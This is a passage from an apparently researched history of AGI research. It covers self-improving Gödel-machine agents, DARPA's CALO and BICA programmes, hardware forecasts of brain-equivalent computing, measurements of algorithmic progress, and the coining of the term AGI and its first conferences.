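Schmidhuber worked on one of the first successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine; *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists him among the machine's authors. An agent that scores well may still be bad at producing better agents, so this system picks parents by the success of all their descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure of success for every agent could simulate the original Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate this value from the descendants it has tested so far.

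*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share their experience instead of evolving along separate branches. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the worst of the top five group-evolving agents scored 58.3 percent, slightly above the 56.7 percent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best. *Hyperagents* (2026) comes closer to Schmidhuber's original idea by letting the system edit the procedure that generates its modifications. This could extend the method beyond programming, where skill at the task and skill at self-modification are nearly the same.

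The highest scores come from Liu and colleagues, apparently for the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives their results as 78.3 percent on a 60-task selection from SWE-bench and 93.3 percent on Polyglot. But they used a newer language model, Qwen3.6, so the difference from the 50 percent in 2025 does not measure progress in self-improvement. To separate the effect of the method from that of the model, researchers would have to run the old and new methods with the same model, tasks and computing budget.

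## DARPA's cognitive systems programmes

Goertzel, Voss and Yudkowsky got their money from investors, customers and donors. In the same years, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the United States armed forces, spent far more on machines that could reason and learn. DARPA started a "cognitive systems" initiative in 2002. Researchers in its main programme built an office assistant that learned from its user, while a smaller programme funded plans for software modelled on the human brain.

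### Why DARPA wanted computers that reason

Ronald Brachman, an expert on storing knowledge in forms that programs can reason with, became director of DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office in 2002. His case for the initiative began with the growing size of ordinary software. Faster chips had let programmers write ever larger programs, some over five million lines long. The extra code gave intruders more ways in, added more ways for programs to fail, and made them take longer to learn. Brachman concluded that still faster chips would make this worse, and that computers needed to understand enough of what they were doing to handle problems themselves.

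When it launched the initiative, DARPA asked for systems that could reason with large amounts of knowledge, learn from experience, explain themselves, take instructions in ordinary language and respond sensibly to surprises. It also wanted them to be aware of their own behaviour and to have the imagination to invent scenarios and plan for them. In a 2004 talk published by DARPA, programme manager David Gunning compared using existing automated assistants to talking to "an idiot savant from Mars" and complained that they had none of these abilities.

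Brachman knew that many people thought AI had failed. He answered that learning programs and speech recognition were now in commercial use, that chips as complex as a primate's brain were in sight, and that new imaging methods were showing neuroscientists how the brain works. He thought it might take another one or two dozen years to achieve most of the goal. *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (Brachman and Lemnios, 2002) placed the plan in the tradition of J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first director, who had wanted people and computers to work as partners.

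DARPA had tried to build whole minds before, as Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) recalled in *DARPA's Impact on AI*. In the 1980s it paid for the Pilot's Associate, an adviser for fighter pilots. One team, at Lockheed, built five expert systems for it that could exchange data. When the engineers first ran them together, each system followed its own strategy, and the pilot got conflicting advice. To fix this, the team had to add a shared model of the pilot's plans and goals. This supports Goertzel's view that good parts do not automatically make a good mind, though the engineers did not have to rebuild all the parts.

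Brachman's office started from a sketch of a complete mind, with perception, action, short- and long-term memory, and reactive, deliberative and reflective processes. A driver, for example, uses reactive processes to stay in the lane, deliberative ones to choose a route, and reflective ones to notice that the search for a shortcut is failing and try something else. The sketch had no separate box for learning, because Brachman expected every part to learn.

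### CALO, an assistant that learns

DARPA's first planned product was a personal assistant. Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (2004) reported that it was meant to learn from experience and anticipate its user's needs, and that DARPA was not trying to build HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. DARPA awarded contracts for the programme, later called the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), to Carnegie Mellon University and SRI International, a research institute in California. Carnegie Mellon's assistant was called RADAR, and SRI's was CALO, the "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes".

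SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project's history, describes PAL as a five-year, $150 million programme with more than 300 researchers at 22 institutions, but Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, remembered more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities on CALO alone. If SRI's figures are right, the budget was about $100,000 per researcher per year, including equipment and overheads, so probably many of them worked on it only part-time.

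University groups did basic research on subjects such as combining logic with probability. A second tier of researchers built the best results into the CALO assistant, and a third adapted it for military commanders. CALO had separate managers for information, tasks and meetings, which shared a store of knowledge. It could sort email, gather the documents for a meeting, transcribe the discussion and learn a routine task from a demonstration. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants that Learn* describes a component that recorded a formal justification for CALO's actions and translated it into an explanation for the user.

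The scheduling assistant, PTIME, learned from its user's choices. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) gives the example of a user typing "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". PTIME turned this request into constraints, which it could relax if no time satisfied them all. It usually offered about ten possible schedules, some of which might move existing meetings. When the user chose one, PTIME treated the choice as evidence of their preferences and adjusted how it ranked options the next time.

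### The yearly test

PAL's teams had to pass a test each year to keep their funding. For CALO's test, SRI staff used the assistant for a week in a dedicated office, doing realistic work. An independent evaluator then put the same questions to two versions of CALO. One kept what it had learned during the week, while the other had only what its programmers had given it. The difference between their scores was meant to measure learning. Lenat had made no such comparison for Eurisko.

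One question asked CALO to rank several times for a meeting. The evaluator compared its ranking with a model answer by counting pairs of times:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

score = 2 × (τ + 1)

A ranking of five times contains ten pairs. If CALO put eight of them in the right order, τ was 0.6 and the score was 3.2 out of 4. But random rankings have an average τ of 0 and an average score of 2, so the version without learning could expect half marks by guessing. Some other questions had only two possible answers, and the evaluator asked each in three variants. If both answers were equally likely, a program that always gave the same one would get at least two of the three right half the time, so scoring of this kind could hide real learning.

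A more basic limit was that CALO's developers knew the types of question in advance, including about 60 on time management, and prepared the system for them. They did not know which people and meetings the evaluator would ask about. The test could therefore show that CALO had learned new facts and preferences, but not that it could learn kinds of task the developers had not foreseen. Yorke-Smith, who had worked on PTIME, also concluded that the evaluation gave too little weight to whether people would find the assistant useful.

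Carnegie Mellon's test of RADAR measured its usefulness directly. In *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System*, Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues (2007) describe how volunteers took over from an absent conference planner just after the conference had lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. Each volunteer had two hours to repair the schedule, update the website and brief the chair, using an inbox of 107 messages, 42 of them irrelevant. Outside evaluators designed the score, which ran from 0 to 1 and depended mainly on the schedule.

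| Software | Volunteers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office programs | 29 | 0.452 |
| RADAR without learning | 34 | 0.492 |
| RADAR with learning | 32 | 0.605 |

Learning accounted for 0.113 of the total gain of 0.153, or about three-quarters. Steinfeld and colleagues counted only what RADAR had learned through normal use, such as by asking its user how many people a room held, and excluded information that someone had copied in, such as the specifications of every building. The comparison between the two versions of RADAR is fairly strong evidence that the learning helped. The comparison with ordinary programs is weaker, because the volunteers who used those programs took the test several months earlier.

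Learning also changed how the volunteers worked. Of those using RADAR without learning, 56 percent wrote a briefing, compared with 28 percent of those using the version that had learned, so learning lowered the score for that part of the job. Testing each component alone would not have revealed this. But all the volunteers did the same kind of work, so the results don't show whether RADAR could have learned a different job.

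### Siri

Cheyer used CALO every day, and his team made lighter versions of it. One result was Active Ontologies, a toolkit for connecting services and adding new ones. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) traces PAL's influence on Siri to this design. As the DARPA money ran out, SRI paid for a consumer version, and in 2007 it spun out a company, Siri, whose technology was based on Active Ontologies. A few weeks after Siri appeared as a free iPhone app, Steve Jobs called the founders and persuaded them to sell the company to Apple. Apple built Siri into the iPhone 4S in 2011.

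PAL therefore has a good claim to be Siri's origin, but Siri was much narrower than CALO. Brachman and colleagues acknowledge that the research went well beyond the commercial product. Siri drew most clearly on the framework for connecting services, whereas DARPA had mainly paid for an assistant that would learn on the job. DARPA reports that elements of PAL also went into the Army's Command Post of the Future, which combines information from many sources in one display.

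### A plan to copy the brain

In 2005 DARPA started a second programme, Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009), a blog post that reprints the call for proposals, gives the ultimate aim as computer models that would "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations". In the first phase, from October 2005 to November 2006, researchers at about fifteen institutions worked on theories and designs. They were to build and test the models in the second phase.

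Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, an article from 2006, describes several of the designs:

- Randall O'Reilly's group at the University of Colorado wanted to join its existing models of three brain areas. One could recognise 100 everyday objects at different sizes and angles. The others did standard laboratory tests of memory and of mental control.
- Mark Gluck's group at Rutgers University started from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and wanted to connect it with sensation, learning and action.
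- Richard Granger of the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues tried to work out what operation each brain circuit performs. They hoped to find a basic set of operations from which the brain assembles complex behaviour.

Another team designed a self-aware agent for virtual worlds because it believed that human-like mental growth requires self-awareness. O'Reilly expected major progress within five to ten years "just by gluing these existing models together". Experience with the Pilot's Associate suggested that combining models might not be so easy.

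DARPA never funded the second phase. Coughlin (2007) reported in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* that the first phase had a budget of about $9.5 million and that the second would have cost $50 million to $100 million over five years. Gunning confirmed that DARPA had dropped it, and a spokeswoman cited "changing priorities" without saying what they were. Critics suspected that DARPA was moving money from basic research to projects that could quickly help troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, but an analyst who followed its budget had seen no convincing evidence of this.

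PAL continued, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) shows that the agency still spent $122.8 million on cognitive computing in the 2009 fiscal year, so a general retreat from cognitive systems does not explain well why BICA lost out. A more plausible reason is that its progress was hard to measure, as O'Reilly conceded to Coughlin. One proposed test was to train the software on one video game and then grade it on another. DARPA's race for driverless cars, held in the same years, had a much simpler test. In 2004 no car got more than nine miles along a 142-mile desert course, and in 2005 Stanford University's car won by completing a 132-mile course.

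BICA's researchers had been working on a "cognitive decathlon", a set of varied tasks that would have compared machines with people on a wider range of abilities than Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for human in conversation. *Is the Turing test Still Relevant*, a paper from the programme, observed that almost no leading research group was trying to build a machine that could pass Turing's test. Mueller (2010), who had worked on the decathlon, wrote that DARPA cancelled the programme before anyone could use it. He later published many of the decathlon's tasks as free software. The name BICA survived in a series of academic meetings.

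### Was it research on general intelligence?

The people involved in BICA described its goal differently. O'Reilly told Neurology Reviews that the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". Gunning, who managed the programme, told the same magazine that the goal was "not to create general computer systems that think like humans". He wanted systems for specific applications that could apply what they learned to similar situations.

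In 2020 Brachman and colleagues, including Gunning, described PAL as part of DARPA's long pursuit of general intelligence. They wrote that a generally intelligent system must be able to take on significantly different kinds of tasks. Gunning's 2006 statement is better evidence of what DARPA was funding, at least under BICA, because he made it while the work was under way. CALO partly met the 2020 standard because users could teach it new routines, but only for office work.

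Advocates of general AI had reason to be interested in these programmes. Rolfe and Haugh's study of integrated cognition for DARPA surveyed existing designs, including Soar and Goertzel's Novamente. In Computerworld's *Good Morning, Dave* (2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to reach human intelligence within decades, said of the initiative's military use that it was helpful for autonomous weapons to be intelligent. By Voss's reckoning, however, his third filter would have excluded most of the researchers, because they were working on specialised projects.

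PAL cost more than seven times as much as Webmind Inc. had raised. Even BICA's first phase, which produced only designs, had a budget about 300 times the Singularity Institute's bank balance at the end of 2004. CALO's developers had the years of steady funding that Goertzel wished he had asked for, and they produced a working assistant with measurable learning. But CALO's results do not show what Goertzel's team would have achieved with the same money, because DARPA held CALO to yearly targets for office work. CALO also did not test the idea of a seed AI, because DARPA did not ask for systems that would redesign themselves, although it wanted them to be aware of their own behaviour.

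## Forecasts from computing power, and the gap in software

Faster chips encouraged others besides Brachman. Most people who expected human-level AI within a few decades based their forecasts partly on hardware. They estimated brain-equivalent computing, the computing speed thought to match a human brain, and used past growth in computing power to predict when a machine would reach it. Vinge had argued this way in 1993, but the most detailed forecasts came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

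All three extrapolated from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. By the late 1990s people used the name for the growth of computing power in general, and gave doubling times from 12 to 24 months. Over fifteen years, a doubling time of 18 months makes computers about 1,000 times faster, while a doubling time of 12 months makes them about 33,000 times faster.

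### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec worked on robot vision, so he started with a part of the nervous system that he could compare with his own programs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, noted that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

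1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, for the whole brain.

The last step is the weakest, because the result depends on how the retina and brain are compared. Moravec compared their volumes. His paper also gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lead to 10<sup>12</sup>. In an earlier forecast, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he had scaled by neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>.

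Moravec found some support for the higher figure in chess. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to a computer running 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second. This is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and could have found a tenth or a hundredth just as plausible.

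The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it in about a decade. He doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person, so he looked for the date when the same speed would cost about $1,000. AI researchers' computers in 1998 typically ran 500 million instructions a second. To reach 10<sup>14</sup>, they would have to become 200,000 times faster, which takes 17.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, they would reach that speed in 2024, in line with Moravec's own forecast of the 2020s. He expected intelligence to take longer, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines of this speed would start rivalling people by 2050.

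Moravec also used hardware to explain why AI had been disappointing. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about a million instructions a second, roughly the level of an insect on his scale. As budgets shrank, AI researchers had moved from the largest machines of the day to minicomputers and then to workstations. After 1990 the speed of their programs doubled every year, and programs soon began to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

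### Counting signals between neurons

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between neurons:

10<sup>11</sup> neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

The exact product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, but Bostrom wanted only the order of magnitude. He treated it as an upper limit because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from background noise. He took Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> as the lower limit.

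The fastest computer of December 1997 ran 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. The lower limit was about six doublings away, so Bostrom expected a supercomputer to reach it between 2004 and 2008. The upper limit was about sixteen doublings away, and he expected a supercomputer to reach it between 2015 and 2024. Researchers in general AI might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to a machine of either speed.

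Kurzweil's figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) fell between these limits. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second, and got 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he settled on 10<sup>16</sup> for reproducing what each region of the brain does and allowed 10<sup>19</sup> for copying a particular person's brain in detail. He also predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

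| Forecaster | Method | Operations a second | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Scale up from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2020s, for about $1,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Count every signal | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2015–2024, best supercomputer |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Count connections | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | About 2020, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Reproduce each region's function | 10<sup>16</sup> | About 2020, for $1,000 |

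The figures differ by as much as a factor of 1,000 because the three men estimated slightly different things. Moravec estimated how much computing an efficient program needs to do the job of a block of about a thousand neurons. His answer works out to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Bostrom's upper limit accounts for every neuron separately.

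Bostrom noted that the lower figure assumed programmers could write efficient replacements for blocks of neurons. To do that, they have to know what each block does, and they might not find out until they had already built a whole artificial brain using the method that needs more computing power. A team with poor software might therefore need 1,000 times as much hardware as a team with good software, so even the hardware estimates depended on a guess about software.

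### Six times the hardware in 3.9 years

Yudkowsky's comparison of chips with brains combined two changes. In the evolution from early hominids to modern humans, brains tripled in size relative to the body, and the prefrontal region also became twice as large as expected for a primate with a brain that size. Together these changes make a sixfold increase. Since 2<sup>2.58</sup> is about 6, computers need about 2.6 doublings to grow by the same factor, and at 18 months each this takes

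2.58 × 1.5 years ≈ 3.9 years.

The arithmetic is right, but evolution also changed how the brain was organised during those five million years. A computer that becomes six times faster only runs the same program six times faster. Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans, yet lack human-level language and abstract thought. He suspected that the difference might be due to a few simple changes in the cortex. If so, programmers might have little to add, but they would still have to find out what those changes were.

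The comparison also leaves out the difference in starting points. Early hominids could already see, move, learn and live in groups, so the extra brain tissue improved a working mind. A personal computer in 2002 had no mind to improve. Yudkowsky himself thought a human might have millions or hundreds of millions of times its processing power, so making it six times faster would hardly have narrowed the gap.

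### What spare computing would do

People drew two very different conclusions from the prospect of cheap hardware. One was that small teams had a chance. In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky considered what would happen when a promising seed AI reached the limits of the institute's own computers. The institute might already have an adequate machine in the basement, or might have to rent one for a few days for a couple of million dollars. If no adequate machine existed, the researchers would keep working and try again when a much better supercomputer came out. Moore's law would ease each of these problems over time. If prices halved every 18 months, the computing power of a $20 million machine would cost about $20,000 fifteen years later.

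The other conclusion was that a late breakthrough would be more sudden than an early one. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raised the possibility that someone would discover the "secret sauce" of AI when the computing power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful. The unused capacity, or overhang, would then come into use all at once.

Suppose a program for an artificial mind needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. If someone writes it when only one supercomputer is that fast, there will be a single artificial mind, and other people will have years to get used to it. If someone writes it fifteen years later, the same money will run 1,000 copies, or perhaps one copy thinking 1,000 times faster. The cheap hardware that would help a small team most would also leave everyone else the least time to respond.

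Both conclusions rested on the assumption that researchers could find the program with much less computing power than they would need to run it.

### The objection that programs do not keep up

Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the programming language Pascal, complained in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that programs were getting slower more quickly than computers were getting faster. An interactive text editor once needed only about 8,000 bytes of memory, but by 1995 editors needed a hundred times as much. He blamed rushed development and the habit of adding every feature that customers might want.

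Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, used a similar observation against believers in the Singularity in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He argued that large programs are brittle, that they use up whatever speed faster chips provide, and that nobody had found a way to make them improve as chips do. On this view, a computer as fast as a brain would still be running bad software. Webmind, which ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it properly, suggests that he was at least partly right.

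Kurzweil replied that some programs had improved enormously. In 1985, speech-recognition software cost $5,000 and recognised 1,000 words, while in 2000 a $50 program recognised 100,000. But the later program also ran on faster computers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better programming.

Moravec had already described a more promising answer to the objection, which was to have programs learn what programmers could not write. When computers ran at about 10 million instructions a second, programs for reading print relied on handmade descriptions of the parts of letters. Above 100 million, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best soon learned everything that way. If this continued, faster chips would lead to better software even if programmers became no more skilful.

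In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom accepted that it was hard to analyse rigorously how long the software would take, but added that this was just as much a problem for people confident that AI would never arrive. He was right about that, but this uncertainty also means that hardware forecasts are little help in predicting when the first artificial mind will arrive.

### When the machines arrived

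IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure within the period that Bostrom had forecast, and had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second by October 2005. IBM's Summit supercomputer, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed Bostrom's upper limit of 10<sup>17</sup> in 2018, again on schedule. Moravec's forecast for cheap machines was also good. In the early 2020s, graphics cards costing between $1,000 and $2,000 reached 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at the low numerical precision that neural networks use. Kurzweil had wrongly expected about a hundred times that speed for the same money by 2020.

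The first of these machines did not lead to an artificial mind. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and he wrote the same in March 2008. By then he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

He had also misjudged where the software would come from. In 1998 he thought that backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale. He made what he called a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough for programmers to copy them. Engineers instead kept backpropagation and used it to train far larger networks, designed to suit parallel chips, on much of the public internet. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, describes how developers build a large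 computer, use it to train a model to predict a huge collection of data, and then apply other techniques to bring out the abilities the model has acquired.

Training takes far more computing than the forecasts of brain speed might suggest. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. That would have taken about a century on a machine running at Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and about five weeks at Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>17</sup>. So even if someone had worked out the right design in 2000, a small team with a few ordinary computers could not have trained it.

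This also weakens the overhang argument. Researchers needed the largest computers available to make the right program, so they could not discover it first and look for computers later. But once training is finished, the model's owners can run many copies of it on the same machines. Moravec had foreseen this part quite accurately. He expected supercomputers "at the factory" to learn from large sets of examples, and manufacturers to then copy the results into many cheaper robots.

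### Measuring the progress of software

Training models gave researchers a way to measure progress in software separately from hardware, which Lanier and Kurzweil had lacked. Researchers choose a score and record how much computing a model needs to reach it with each year's methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. By this measure, software was improving faster than chips, the reverse of what Wirth had seen in text editors.

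A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, offers an even cleaner test because the hardware stays the same. Volunteers race to train a small language model, with 124 million adjustable numbers, to a fixed level of accuracy on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements eventually cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. Chips that double in speed every 18 months would need seven and a half years for the same gain.

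METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each one-percent improvement, much of it on ideas that failed. It also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1 and 1.5 percent, respectively, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR cautioned that changes that speed up a tiny model may do little for one a thousand times larger.

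*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason for this caution. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing. If they are right, the gain from better software depends on the hardware, so one cannot simply multiply the two contributions. A researcher who had invented the transformer in 2000 would have seen little benefit from it on the computers of the time, and might well have given it up.

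Others disagree about whether recent gains come from better methods or better data. Developers can train a model on text written by a stronger model, so some of an apparent gain in efficiency may really come from earlier computing. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate, argues that this can't be the whole explanation. It compares families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and finds a more than tenfold reduction in the computing needed, without any such data. It attributes a twofold reduction to a new training method called Muon alone.

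### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A token is a word or part of a word. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, the loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p<sub>i</sub>*

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, and the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to a choice among 2.1.

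The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped steeply. OpenAI also describes the change in 2026 as a steep acceleration. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed, because each tenfold increase in computing normally lowers the loss by less than the one before.

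Models also improved a great deal during the flat years, in ways this measure does not capture. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, a technique that does not reduce pretraining loss.

Some of the change in the loss might be measurement error. OpenAI used little text for the test, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Newer models also divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which can change the loss per token. But OpenAI made that switch with GPT-4o, long before 2026, so it is unlikely to explain the recent drop.

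OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and reached a different conclusion about that company. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing as the cause and guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that guess from the public version.

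Both accounts may be right, since they concern different companies and different measures. To separate the causes, outsiders would need to know how much computing went into each model and how well the older methods would have done with the same amount.

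## How the research became a field called AGI

Goertzel, Voss, Wang, Hutter and Yudkowsky shared a goal but almost no methods, and in 2001 they had no agreed name for their work. Over the next ten years they acquired a name, a book, a yearly conference, a journal and a society, but still had no common theory or test.

### "Real AI" and its replacement

When Goertzel and Pennachin began collecting chapters for their book in 2001, their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew this was too controversial, presumably because it implied that everyone else's AI was not real. Around 2002 he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for him at Webmind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not love the phrase but soon decided it was better than the alternatives.

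One alternative was "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using, but Goertzel thought its opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly insulting name for a chess player like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" another meaning, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. "AGI" had the advantage of echoing general intelligence, or *g*, the psychologists' term for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel admitted that all three words had faults, because "artificial" suggests a tool, no real system is completely general, and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

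A few years later somebody told him that Mark Gubrud, a physicist in Maryland, had used the term in 1997. TIME credits Gubrud with the first use and Legg with arriving at the phrase independently. The earliest known use was in a warning about an arms race. Gubrud was writing about nanotechnology and international security, and he wanted a term for machines that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He worked not far from Goertzel's home, but the two men did not meet until the second AGI conference in 2009.

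### The book

Springer, a large scientific publisher, published *Artificial General Intelligence* at the end of November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. The series' advisory board included Brachman, who had started DARPA's cognitive systems initiative, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Their membership doesn't mean they endorsed the book, but the series was a much more respectable venue than those that had published Goertzel's earlier accounts of Webmind. Most of the chapters were already three or four years old.

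In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that they were giving it one. They said it differed from other AI research in aiming to engineer general intelligence "in the short term". This excluded narrow AI and pure theory that offers no technical details for building anything. But they admitted that some of the book's chapters came close to pure theory. They had kept these because the ideas seemed likely to lead to practical designs later, or fitted designs that other contributors had proposed.

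They also defended their label against "human-level intelligence", the phrase mainstream researchers were starting to use. People are good at some tasks and bad at others, so it is hard to say what "human level" would mean for a machine that works quite differently from a person. They pointed to the mathematics of Hutter and Schmidhuber for a definition of the goal, but accepted that it was not a practical way to design anything.

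The editors acknowledged that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term", that the goal was mostly unrealised, and that none of the chapters claimed to contain a complete solution. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard from scientists who thought AGI possible were five to ten years, and the most pessimistic were centuries. Given that range, the phrase "in the short term" reflected the editors' intentions more than the state of the research. They concluded more modestly that the chapters together represented conceptual progress and that the direct pursuit of AGI deserved significant attention.

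### From a symposium to a conference

Mainstream researchers had begun holding meetings on the subject before the book came out. The most important organization in American AI research was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had a different full name until 2007.

| Meeting | Date and place | Recorded size | Organisers and sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI symposium on human-level intelligence | October 2004, Arlington, Virginia | No figure | AAAI |
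| AGI workshop | May 2006, Bethesda, Maryland | About 40 researchers | Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute |
| Dartmouth anniversary | July 2006, Dartmouth College | No figure | Dartmouth, General Electric, the Whittemore Foundation, DARPA |
| First AGI conference | March 2008, Memphis | 100 researchers, as billed | AAAI, University of Memphis, FedEx Institute of Technology, Novamente and others |
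| Second AGI conference | March 2009, Arlington, Virginia | 67 papers submitted | AAAI, Kurzweil |
| Fourth AGI conference | 2011, Google's headquarters, California | More than 200 people | AAAI, Kurzweil |

The 2004 symposium was one of eight that AAAI ran on the same weekend. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, chaired it with the younger Nicholas Cassimatis. Its stated aim, according to the full title, was to reach human-level intelligence "through integrated systems and research". Goertzel had been arguing for the same approach since Webmind. He welcomed such meetings but was realistic about their size. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference now wanted to talk about human-level intelligence, whereas five years earlier he had seen no sessions on it.

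The Bethesda workshop was the first meeting under the new name. Bruce Klein, the president of Novamente, helped Goertzel organise it, and Wang puts the attendance at around 40. According to KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006), the speakers discussed AGI in general and, more specifically, how a program can connect the relations expressed in language with things outside language. The speakers included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, Sam Adams of IBM, and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to evolve artificial brains in hardware. Yudkowsky also attended.

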